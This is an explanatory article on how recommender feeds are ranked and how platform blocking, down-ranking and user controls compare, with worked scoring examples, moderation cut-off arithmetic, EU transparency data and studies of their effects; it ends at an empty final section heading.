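# User controls in recommender systems compared with content blocking and down-ranking

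## How a feed is ranked and where users and platforms can intervene

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, from a collection too large to browse. Such systems produce TikTok's "For You" page, Facebook's home feed and the suggestions beside a YouTube video. Most of them record what a person clicks, likes, replies to or watches, and favour items likely to prompt more of these actions.

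Both platforms and users can deliberately change what a feed shows. A platform can delete a post or show it to fewer people. A user can mute a word, press "not interested", pick topics or, on some newer systems, write a request in ordinary language. These controls act at different points in the software, and where they act largely determines what they can achieve.

Outsiders know far more about the feed of X, formerly Twitter, than about any other, because X published large parts of its ranking code in 2023 and has released several versions since. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, call it the first very large platform to do so in such detail. They traced the 2025 version, about 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished timeline. Most precise public knowledge of ranking therefore concerns X, though documents from Meta and TikTok fit the same outline.

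### From the whole stock to one screen

Running an elaborate prediction model over every post for every visitor would take too much computation, so the first stage, candidate retrieval, narrows the pool with less demanding methods. On X in 2025, this stage left about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the person follows and the rest from accounts they don't. To find posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, the current system turns the person's history and each post into a list of numbers, then takes the posts whose numbers best match the person's, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its code. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes a similar mix of "connected" and "recommended" content on Facebook.

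Retrieval matters because a post that never enters the pool cannot reach the screen, whatever the later stages do. For this reason, *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for steering feeds with written requests, recommends applying those requests to retrieval as well as to the ranking of a small pool. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is unrelated to the platform X, gives an example of retrieval's effect. After engineers at TikTok added a single new retrieval source, engagement with the class of content it served rose by about 4.1%, and overall engagement rose by about 0.01%.

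Next, a model estimates how likely this person is to take each of several actions on each candidate. X lists fifteen actions, most of which the platform wants, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a click or time spent on the post. The four it does not want are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a prediction of how long the person will look at the post. These measured or predicted actions are called engagement signals.

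The recommender then has to boil a dozen or more predictions down to one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, which Carroll and colleagues write as

score(u,i) = Σ w_k f_k(u,i)

Here u is the person, i is the item, f_k is the k-th signal (say, the probability of a reply) and w_k is the weight on that signal. The total is the item's ranking score for that person, and the feed shows the highest-scoring items first. A signal can be independent of the person, such as the likelihood that the item breaks the platform's rules.

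*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the formula's predictions as a forecasting task and its weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. Suppose a holiday photo has a 40% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a quarrelsome post has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. The quarrelsome post ranks first, with a score of 0.43 to the photo's 0.335. In August 2026, X published a reply weight of 5.0. With that weight, the same predictions and a like weight still at 0.5, the photo ranks first, by 0.25 to 0.175.

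Platforms often revise these weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted of the 2023 release, so any figure needs a date. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, a thread on X's code releases, puts the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in December, when the weight on a like was 0.708. X multiplies each weight by the predicted chance of that response, rather than deducting a fixed amount each time somebody presses "not interested". A 1% predicted chance of "not interested" therefore lowers a post's score by about as much as a 79% predicted chance of a like raises it.

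After computing a post's weighted sum, the code adjusts it. Bekavac and Mayer traced one example through the 2025 code, a reply by a paying, "verified" user, ranked for someone who does not follow that user. The reply came from a pool of strangers' posts drawn from about 35 sources. The code checked that the reply was less than 48 hours old and that the viewer had not already seen it. A model predicted fifteen actions, and the weighted sum of those predictions gave a base score. The code then multiplied that score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post was a reply, which left 56% of it. Further filters could remove the post as spam, gore, adult content or violence. Otherwise, it appeared on the screen among advertisements and suggested accounts.

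The 2026 version keeps the general plan, with one round of filters before scoring and another after X has selected the top posts. The first round removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords the person has muted. The second removes deleted posts, spam, and violent or similar content.

The published code is limited evidence of how X ranks its feed. The 0.75 is a default that X can override while the system runs, and the 2025 release replaced all 30 ranking weights with zeros. X partly addressed this in August 2026 by publishing the parameters that weight the different signals, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

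### Blocking, down-ranking and user control

Blocking is a platform's removal of a post or an account so that nobody can see it. Down-ranking leaves the post on the site but lowers it in feeds and recommendations. At the extreme, the recommender never shows the post to anyone, though people can still open it if they look for it. Platforms also call down-ranking "demotion" or "reduction", and critics call it "shadowbanning". A user control is any feature that lets a person deliberately change what a recommender shows them, rather than changing it by watching or clicking. Many sites also use "block" for a person's own choice not to see an account. That is a user control, and "muting" is a less confusing name for it.

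| | Blocking | Down-ranking | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The platform | The platform | The person reading the feed |
| For whom does it apply? | Everyone | Everyone who gets recommendations, often with an exception for the author's followers | That person only |
| At which stage does it act? | The post leaves the stock, or a filter stops it | The ranking score, or exclusion from retrieval | A filter, the ranking score or, in some designs, retrieval |
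| Who can see that it happened? | The author, and anyone who looks for the post | The platform, and sometimes the author | The person who set it |

Platforms often exempt followers when they reduce a post's visibility. In *Do Not Recommend?*, an essay on reduction as a kind of content moderation, Gillespie (2022) cites Twitter's 2020 policy on misleading posts about vaccines. Twitter made labelled posts less visible across the service, but an account's followers could still see them. Reddit's "quarantine" similarly keeps a community's posts available to its subscribers but removes them from everyone else's front page and search results.

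User controls act at more stages than content blocking and down-ranking do. On X, a muted keyword filters out matching posts before they are scored. On Facebook, "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it, so a post with strong predictions can still appear. People seem to grasp this difference quickly once they have both tools. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Pilot*, gave seven people a system for building their own feeds on the social network Bluesky, and the participants treated filters as hard constraints and weights as soft preferences. One liked filters because their effect is "binary". Another avoided them for fear of missing something and worked almost entirely with weights. The sample is very small, but the way participants used the two tools matches how the software works.

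Down-ranking is the hardest of the three to notice. Authors can see when a post has been removed, but a down-ranked post stays where it was, and its poor audience might mean a penalty or just a dull post. X now gives authors some help in telling which. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that in August 2026 X released the code that affects a post's visibility, along with a tool that shows people the labels that might limit their reach. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report, users who have posted ten or more times in the past month can use the tool to get a file of the labels on their account or posts. These disclosures help authors but not readers, who can't tell when a post is missing from their feed.

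Some features combine user control with platform intervention. In 2021 Instagram let people choose whether to "allow", "limit" or "limit even more" sensitive content among its recommendations, with "limit" as the default. This is a personal moderation setting because people choose how much sensitive content reaches their own feeds, but Instagram defined the category and set the default. Gillespie notes that the default showed that the company was already reducing such content for everyone.

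The line between down-ranking and ordinary ranking is no clearer. A multiplier of 0.75 on strangers' posts lowers a post's score as much as an equal penalty for doubtful content. The difference is that the penalty reflects a judgement that something is wrong with the post. Gillespie would go further and treat both moderation and recommendation as ways of governing what people see. That seems right for someone tracing why a post ranked lower, because the arithmetic is the same.

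### Five posts, three interventions

A hypothetical feed has five candidate items. Without intervention, their base scores determine the order, from highest to lowest: political outrage, a doubtful health claim, a friend's photo, football, and a history lecture.

If the platform blocks the health claim, it disappears for everyone and the other four posts fill the gap. Their scores don't change, at least in a system like X's current one, where the model scores each candidate independently of the others. If the platform instead halves the claim's score from 0.80 to 0.40, the claim falls below the lecture's 0.50 and ranks last for everyone. Users would still see the last post in a feed of five, but almost certainly not the last in a pool of 1,700, so a strong enough down-ranking can come close to removing a post from the recommender while leaving it on the site. A milder multiplier of 0.75 would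 give the claim a score of 0.60 and put it in fourth place.

A user might ask for less outrage and more history. The system rates how well each post matches the request from 0 to 1, multiplies that rating by a weight w, and adds the result to the post's base score.

| Post | Base score | Match with request | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political outrage | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
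| Doubtful health claim | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Friend's photo | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Football | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| History lecture | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

At w = 0.6, the order of the feed becomes lecture, photo, football, health claim, outrage. Other users' feeds do not change. The outrage post loses no points and drops to last only because every other post now scores higher.

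At w = 0.1, the request changes all but one of the scores, yet the five posts stay in the same order. A system can therefore apply a user's control without changing what the user sees. The order first changes when w passes 0.3 and the lecture moves above football. The lecture reaches the top once w is above 0.4, and the outrage post reaches the bottom once w is above 0.5. The person typing the request doesn't see these thresholds and doesn't normally choose w. Platforms pick their weights through A/B tests, which compare versions of the system on different groups of users, although Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could let users set w.

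The interventions can also conflict. A second user might ask for exactly the kind of health post that the platform wants to down-rank, so that the doubtful claim fully matches the request and the other four posts don't match at all. With w = 0.6, the result depends on which adjustment the platform applies first. If it halves the base score and then adds the request, the claim gets 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00 and ranks first. If it adds the request and then halves the total, the claim gets 0.70, which ties with the friend's photo and falls below the outrage post. If the platform had blocked the claim, no value of w would bring it back, nor could any value add a history lecture that retrieval never put in the pool.

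## How platforms block and down-rank content

The health claim in the hypothetical feed lost half its score because the platform had already judged it doubtful. To judge a real post, a platform has to find it among everything people upload and decide how sure it needs to be before acting. It can then remove the post, keep it out of recommendations, lower its score or leave it alone.

### From a written rule to a penalty

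A platform that forbids dangerous medical advice, such as a video promoting a herbal drink as a cure for cancer, has usually written that rule itself. According to European Commission figures in Agence Europe's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years*, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than acting on reports of illegal content.

Platforms start most enforcement themselves, though viewers can also report videos. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the actions that eight large platforms reported under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. The platforms took the vast majority of these actions on their own initiative.

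*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) explains that software finds such posts by matching or by prediction. Matching compares an upload with files the platform has already identified, and platforms use it mostly for terrorist or copyrighted material. A new video about a herbal drink matches nothing, so the platform needs a classifier, a model that learns from posts human raters have judged and then estimates how likely a new post is to break the rule.

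Whether a platform removes or down-ranks a post depends on the post's classifier score and the platform's cut-offs. According to Gillespie, Facebook seemed in 2022 to use the same classifiers for both, removing the posts with the highest scores and down-ranking those that scored a little lower. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes an earlier study of a similar system for Facebook comments, which hid some and removed others according to a continuous score for rule-breaking. Facebook notified commenters only when it removed their comments.

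YouTube built a separate classifier for videos it wanted to down-rank. YouTube gives the raters who supply the training data more time per video than moderators usually get, and encourages them to look up the claims in the videos. The raters use the same manual that Google uses to train people who rate the quality of search results.

If the platform removes only posts that score 0.95 or higher, the cancer video stays on the site. If it demotes posts that score 0.5 or higher, it can use several methods Gillespie describes. It can leave the video out of candidate retrieval or lower its ranking score, and it can apply either measure only to some people, for instance by age or region.

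A weakness of lowering a video's score is that the video can still rank high for people whose viewing history it closely fits. The people most likely to see the cancer video after a demotion are therefore those who already watch a lot of videos like it.

### Why platforms demote on weaker evidence

An example with invented numbers shows why a platform might act on a classifier score of 0.7. Of 100,000 posts, 1,000 break a rule. The classifier scores 500 posts at 0.95 or above, and 485 of these break the rule. Another 600 posts score between 0.5 and 0.95, and 360 of these break it. The other 155 rule-breaking posts score below 0.5, so the platform misses them. Each post would normally get 1,000 views, and demotion cuts that by 80%.

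| Policy | Views of rule-breaking posts | Innocent posts removed | Innocent posts demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove from 0.95 | 515,000 | 15 | 0 |
| Remove from 0.5 | 155,000 | 255 | 0 |
| Remove from 0.95, demote from 0.5 to 0.95 | 227,000 | 15 | 240 |

Lowering the removal cut-off from 0.95 to 0.5 catches 360 more offending posts but multiplies the number of innocent posts removed by 17. Demoting the posts that score between the two cut-offs, instead of removing them, achieves 80% of the extra benefit and keeps the 240 innocent posts among them on the site, with a fifth of their audience.

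More generally, acting on a post is better than leaving it alone when

p × b > (1 − p) × h

Here p is the probability that the post breaks the rule, b is the good that acting does if the post breaks the rule, and h is the harm that acting does if it doesn't. The cut-off for p is h / (h + b). If removing an innocent post does 19 times as much harm as removing an offending one does good, the cut-off for removal is 19/20, or 0.95.

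Demotion doesn't necessarily warrant a lower cut-off than removal. It prevents only 80% of the views, so b falls from 1 to 0.8. If h, the harm to an innocent author, also falls by a fifth, from 19 to 15.2, the cut-off stays at 0.95. The cut-off drops to 0.5 only if h falls to 0.8, about 4% of the harm of a wrongful removal.

A wrongful demotion is probably milder than the lost views suggest, because the post stays up, its link still works and followers may still see it. But an author who depends on recommendations loses most of their audience whether the post is demoted or removed, and one who never hears about the penalty can't appeal against it. Compared with removal, demotion probably spares the platform more trouble than it spares the author. Platform employees told Gillespie informally that demotion is less politically risky than removal, which draws accusations of censorship. Platforms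 may therefore set a low cut-off for demotion partly because it produces few complaints.

In the EU reports, Facebook put the precision of its automated moderation at 96% and its recall at 52% for the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flags. In the invented example, removing posts that score 0.95 or higher gives a precision of 97% and a recall of 48.5%, so a cautious cut-off would produce figures similar to Facebook's.

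YouTube reports a recall of 0.15% and an accuracy of 98.9% for user content. Both figures can be right, since a classifier that flagged nothing would also be very accurate if nearly every video were harmless. But the recall is so far below the other platforms' that YouTube may have measured something different. The companies reported all of these figures, which don't separate demotion from removal.

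Appeals are another rough measure of how often platforms make mistakes. Agence Europe reports that, by the Commission's count, people contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and about 30% of those were reversed. People presumably contest the decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower. Appeals are a much weaker measure of mistaken demotions, because authors often don't notice them.

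### Reduction as moderation, and the trouble with "borderline"

Inside the companies, "trust and safety" teams usually remove content, while down-ranking happens in a ranking system that other teams run to keep people interested. The companies also separate the two in public. For example, YouTube announced its 2019 policy on conspiracy videos under a title about improving recommendations, and presented it as a continuation of its work against clickbait.

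Gillespie argues that reduction is still a form of moderation. It constrains someone's speech and raises the same problems as removal, such as possible bias and the power of whoever judges. But he thinks reduction may be the most mature step platforms have taken, because a healthy public sphere may need somebody to curate it.

Facebook has given several reasons for demoting some posts instead of tightening its rules and removing them. In May 2018 it said users had told it they didn't want to see such posts. That November, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that people engage more with content the closer it gets to the line of what is allowed, wherever that line is, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. If so, a stricter rule would only shift the extra engagement to content near the new line, whereas demotion could reduce it. Zuckerberg cited company research, but Gillespie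 notes that the accompanying graphs only look mathematical, and he doubts the theory of taste behind them. If the theory is wrong, a clearer rule might achieve the same result openly.

Facebook later gave a stronger reason. It said that recommended posts should meet a higher standard because people haven't chosen to follow the accounts that posted them. This reason doesn't depend on any theory of engagement, and it explains why platforms often don't apply these restrictions to what an account's followers see.

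YouTube and Facebook call much of what they demote "borderline content", meaning content that comes close to breaking their rules but doesn't. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, objects that the phrase makes a line the company drew seem natural. It puts complicated behaviour on a single scale from acceptable to unacceptable, and makes it seem obvious that a platform should restrict whatever lies near the line, even though the people who post there may be doing something that matters to them. He also thinks the phrase makes reduction sound like "almost" removal, when it has more in common with a platform's everyday choices about what to emphasise. YouTube's announcement gives him some support, since it listed flat-earth videos alongside phony miracle cures, and it is hard to name a rule that a flat-earth video nearly breaks.

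A middling classifier score can mean either that a post may well break a rule, or that it resembles rule-breaking posts but clearly follows the rules. This ambiguity remains even if, as a platform could argue, the score is a position on a line and the platform needs cut-offs whatever it calls them. Meta has demoted both kinds of post. In a press article that Prasashan reposted, a Meta spokesperson says the company demotes posts "if we predict they likely violate our policies", and according to the article, demotion has spread to content that doesn't violate them.

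The error-rate argument can justify demoting a suspected violation until a human reviewer settles the question, when the platform can remove the post or restore its score. Uncertainty can't justify demoting a post that clearly stays within the rules, because the platform will demote it even after a reviewer confirms that it is allowed. The platform has to defend its view that people should see less of a post it allows. Gillespie thinks the word "borderline" conceals this judgement.

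### What YouTube, Meta and X reduce

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it had started to recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that might harm people by misleading them, for example with false claims about the attacks of September 11. The practice had begun at least a few months earlier. The videos stay on the site and can still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. Later in 2019 YouTube claimed a large drop in the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations, but outsiders can hardly check the figure because YouTube defines the category.

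Meta's list is broader. In March 2022, Facebook's demotion guidelines covered anything close to violating any of its community standards. They also covered posts that users say they dislike, such as clickbait and contest giveaways, and low-quality or inaccurate material, including unoriginal posts and news of unclear origin. Much of this content is annoying rather than dangerous. Reduction began as a way to suppress spam, according to the article on Prasashan. By the time the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents, Facebook was also scoring posts on factors such as their predicted risk to "societal health".

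Facebook also labelled and demoted posts that outside fact-checkers had debunked. In July 2021 the company said it had done this to more than 167 million pieces of COVID-19 content since the start of the pandemic, and had removed over 18 million instances of COVID-19 misinformation.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. It said it would stop demoting fact-checked posts there. It also planned to drop most demotions of posts that its systems only suspected of breaking a rule, and to require more confidence for the rest. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, conceded that the company had gone too far. In the invented example, raising the cut-off for demotion from 0.5 to 0.8 would spare some of the 240 innocent posts, but it would also restore the full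 audience of some of the 360 offending ones.

Meta also demoted an entire subject, reducing political content on Facebook from 2021 until it rolled the policy back in January 2025. Giglietto, in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, studied posts by Italian parliamentarians and dated the policy's first effects to about ten months before the worldwide rollout that Meta announced for July 2022. Company announcements are therefore an unreliable guide to when a demotion starts. The policy also affected posts that were not "borderline", or close to breaking a rule, such as a post about a budget vote.

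X's practice has changed less than its owner's statements about it. Twitter announced in 2018 that it limited the reach of some posts. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he presented this as a scandal in the "Twitter Files", a release of internal documents, and then adopted it as official policy, as Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) recounts. The company described this "visibility filtering" as a way to move beyond the choice of "leave up versus take down", and promised to tell people when it was used. The tool that X released in August 2026, which shows authors the labels on their posts, partly keeps that promise.

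Platforms often combine down-ranking with other penalties. For borderline terrorist and extremist material, *The need for greater transparency* lists down-ranking alongside warning labels, age restrictions and the loss of advertising income.

### How often platforms use each restriction

When Gillespie wrote in 2022, platforms did not publish data on which content they made less visible. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to send the EU a "statement of reasons" each time they restrict content that is illegal or against their terms. The EU publishes these statements in its Transparency Database. *Beyond Removal* (2025) uses the database to study visibility reduction, which it describes as an attempt to balance free speech and safety.

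In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed the database's first 100 days, when eight social media platforms filed 353 million statements of reasons. The database groups restrictions by whether they apply to visibility, accounts, provision of the service or payments. The name "visibility" is misleading because the category includes complete removal, as well as disabling, demotion, age restriction, labelling and "other".

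| Platform | Share of statements that restrict visibility | Most common visibility restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 99.95% | Other |
| LinkedIn | 99.77% | Removal |
| TikTok | 98.30% | Removal |
| YouTube | 98.04% | Removal |
| Snapchat | 80.15% | Disabling |
| X | 71.44% | Other |
| Instagram | 44.11% | Removal |
| Facebook | 42.87% | Removal |

Demotion was not the most common restriction on any of the eight platforms, but this doesn't show that demotion is rare. Pinterest and X put most of their visibility restrictions under "other", which could include demotions. Some demotions may also go unreported, because a company that says borderline content doesn't break its terms may conclude that it doesn't have to issue a statement when it demotes that content.

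The later data have similar problems. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and often couldn't tell why a platform had acted. For example, TikTok gave only generic reasons in its statements when it suspended accounts en masse on 10 May 2024.

X files statements in the database only about illegal content. Its separate transparency report for the second half of 2025 counted 20.87 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, none of which were in the database. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on user content, but the database held only 170,000. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the database falls short of its regulatory objectives. The database also can't be used to estimate reliably how often platforms demote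 content.

Demotion may still be common for particular kinds of content. The American Mind's *Welcome to Online Censorship 2.0*, an opinion piece that regards limits on reach as censorship, argues that such limits are already the main way platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. It bases this on platforms' reports to the EU, including X's of April 2024. Facebook's COVID-19 figures, which are narrower but more direct evidence, suggest that it demoted disputed claims far more often than it removed them. Most statements in the database concern other kinds of content. The most common grounds in the first 100 days were pornography and content outside the "scope" of the service, a category that includes nudity and banned goods. Platforms usually have less reason to leave such content up.

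## What blocking and down-ranking change for audiences and authors

When a platform restricts a post, fewer people should see it. The platform may also hope that the author will behave better, or that readers will become less hostile to each other. Researchers have good evidence on exposure, conflicting evidence on authors' behavior, and a few recent experiments on readers' attitudes.

### What happens after a removal

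Outside researchers can't remove posts themselves, but they can study the effects of removal by reporting posts at random. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) took 6,148 tweets from July and August 2020, reported a random half for hateful conduct, and tracked the accounts for three weeks. About 98% of the tweets contained a slur about disability, mostly in replies attacking another user, and the rest contained a Holocaust-denial term.

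Twitter removed 3.5% of the tweets in the reported half and 2.1% of the others. The reported authors didn't become significantly less active, and hateful tweets made up about the same share of what they posted. But the people those authors had replied to became more active. Judging by their tweets and likes, they spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or 10 minutes a week. The increase was 13% among people the tweet had attacked.

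Jiménez-Durán's experiment is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that content moderation "does not necessarily moderate users", because reporting a tweet rarely got it removed. Roughly 3,000 reports led to about 43 extra removals. Even if all 43 authors had stopped posting hate, the average for the whole group would barely have changed.

The increase among the people attacked is puzzling for the same reason. If it came only from the extra removals, each removal would have had to add about 36 hours of activity over three weeks, for people who normally spent about five hours. Twitter may also have locked some authors' accounts, which outsiders couldn't observe, and told the people who had complained about them. Chance could also explain part of the increase.

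A second experiment, in September 2021, tested whether moderation affects people's willingness to leave. Jiménez-Durán asked about 3,000 American Twitter users how much they would want to be paid to give up social media for a week. Beforehand, half learned that Twitter acted against 3.6% of hateful tweets within a month, and half learned that it acted against 9.1%. Both figures were true, under different definitions of hate. The average amount requested was nearly $34, and people who saw the higher figure asked for 15 cents less, which is not a significant difference. But the participants' median guess had been 36%, so most people in both groups learned that Twitter acted against far fewer hateful tweets than they thought. The payment also covered giving up seven platforms, which would make any change in how much people valued Twitter harder to detect.

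On Facebook, deletion had a clearer effect on authors. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) analysed 412 million comments from the summer of 2022 that Facebook's software had scored for violence and incitement. Comments just above and below the cut-off for hiding or deletion are nearly alike, so comparing what happened after each gives a good estimate of the penalty's effect.

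When Facebook deleted a first-time offender's comment, the number of comments it hid or deleted from that person over the next week fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.11. These users also wrote about a third fewer comments that week. They gradually went back to commenting as much as before, but the fall in rule-breaking lasted at least four weeks. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or anyone else in the thread.

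*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* suggests that deletion worked better than hiding because Facebook told authors about it, since people can't learn from a penalty they don't know about. That is plausible, but the deleted and hidden comments also differed in severity, and readers could still choose to see the hidden ones.

Some evidence suggests that content moderation has effects offline. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz studied a German law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. Under the law, posts became less hateful and people used the moderated platforms more. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. The law concerns removal, so the result may not apply to down-ranking.

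### How much less people see

Two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, measured how hiding content affects exposure. Each had 100,000 users. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them. Many people had already read them by then, and views of such comments fell by only 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Google's Perspective software to score posts and comments for "toxicity" almost as soon as they appeared, and hid anything that scored 0.7 or more out of 1. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and of offensive comments by about 70%.

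Users with the filter did not visit, read or post significantly more or less than people without it in either trial. They also wrote as much offensive content as before. According to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, the second trial rules out the possibility that the filter was too weak to change behaviour. But offensive posts were rare on Nextdoor, at about one in every 1,750 posts that people in the unfiltered group viewed, so hiding nearly all of them hardly changes a feed. The trials are therefore weak evidence about platforms where people see such posts every day.

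Facebook's penalty for repeatedly sharing misinformation goes further, because it demotes everything an account posts. Facebook first applied some form of the penalty to pages, groups and websites, then extended it to individuals in 2021 (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*). A Facebook employee described the rule to a journalist as two strikes in 90 days. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek tested whether the penalty worked in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*. They couldn't see how many people viewed each post, so they counted likes, shares and comments.

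| Type of publisher | How the researchers found them | Number | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | An administrator had posted Facebook's notice of the penalty | About 80 | −16% |
| Groups | They shared two or more false links within 90 days | 138 | −31% |
| Websites with widely shared links | They published two or more false articles within 90 days | 275 | −41% |
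| Websites, including smaller ones | They published two or more false articles within 90 days | 168 | −47% |

The researchers didn't have Facebook's full list of strikes, so they will have misjudged when some penalties began and ended. They think the true reductions were larger. But Facebook didn't assign the penalties at random, and a website may differ in other ways during the months when it publishes false stories.

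The penalty doesn't seem to have shrunk these publishers' audiences in the long run. The groups' total daily engagement showed no trend over 2021. The websites' total engagement on Facebook did fall from mid-2020, but their engagement on Twitter followed the same pattern. Twitter had no partnership with fact-checkers, so Facebook's policy probably wasn't the cause.

The penalty also did not reform the groups, even though Facebook had told their administrators about it. In the median group, 10% of links went to sites with low credibility, both before and after the notice. Notice alone is evidently not enough to change what people post. These administrators also had an easier option than reforming their groups, since Facebook lifted a strike if they deleted the offending post. Vincent and colleagues recommend that a deleted post still count as half a strike.

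In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from late 2019, YouTube claimed that its demotions had reduced viewing of borderline videos. It reported that it had made more than 30 changes to its recommendations since January, and that over that time Americans' watch time of borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by an average of 70%. This is the company's own figure, and it compares January with a 28-day period in September and October, with no control group. The South China Morning Post pointed out that YouTube didn't say how much time people still spent watching these videos.

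The newspaper also described the figure as a 70% cut in the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos, which is a much stronger claim because people also reach these videos through search, outside links and their own subscriptions. If recommendations from unfamiliar channels had supplied half of all viewing of these videos, a 70% drop in that half would reduce the total by 35%, and by less if some viewers went looking for the videos themselves. By YouTube's count, borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched.

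### Whether a less hostile feed changes attitudes

Unlike these studies, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) measured what readers thought or felt, on X during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

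The researchers didn't need X's cooperation because their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds before they appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met this standard.

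After three days with normal feeds, participants spent a week in one of two experiments. In the first (727 people), the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the second (529 people), it added hostile posts that matched each person's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed in X's order.

Down-ranking cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. In a survey afterwards, participants who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, participants who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for down-ranking runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large, but the opposite result in the second experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. Participants with less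 hostile feeds also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and sadness (by about 4) while scrolling, but they reported no such difference in the survey afterwards.

A week is too short to show whether the change lasts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that ran for six months with 9,386 people, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The researchers tested five ways of ranking, most of which added or promoted posts that might reduce hostility, such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average across the five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Their wider index of polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

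Only one of the five rankings down-ranked posts for being toxic. It also promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity, and it reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. A version that only promoted such posts had no significant effect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart, so these results don't show that the down-ranking made the difference.

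Both studies compare their effects with the long rise in hostility between American parties, which Stray and colleagues put at about 0.6 degrees a year. An effect of 1.5 degrees therefore equals two and a half years of that rise. This comparison makes a small effect sound rather large. However, the researchers expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because they couldn't change what people saw in mobile apps.

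Earlier experiments by academics working with Meta found no effect on polarization. One of them, during the 2020 election, down-ranked sources that shared a user's politics. The most likely reason the results differ is that Piccardi and colleagues demoted posts for their hostility, whereas a like-minded source may post plenty of mild material. If so, demoting hostile posts can improve attitudes slightly, but demoting one side's posts in general probably won't.

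Such changes may cost the platform money. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time there and saw fewer advertisements. The 2024 version of the X experiment found no significant change in time spent, but it could easily have missed a small loss. In the six-month experiment, use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The team doesn't know why the platforms differed. Users also rated their experiences slightly worse, so reducing hostility in a feed doesn't necessarily make people enjoy it more.

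### Which posts and people bear the mistakes

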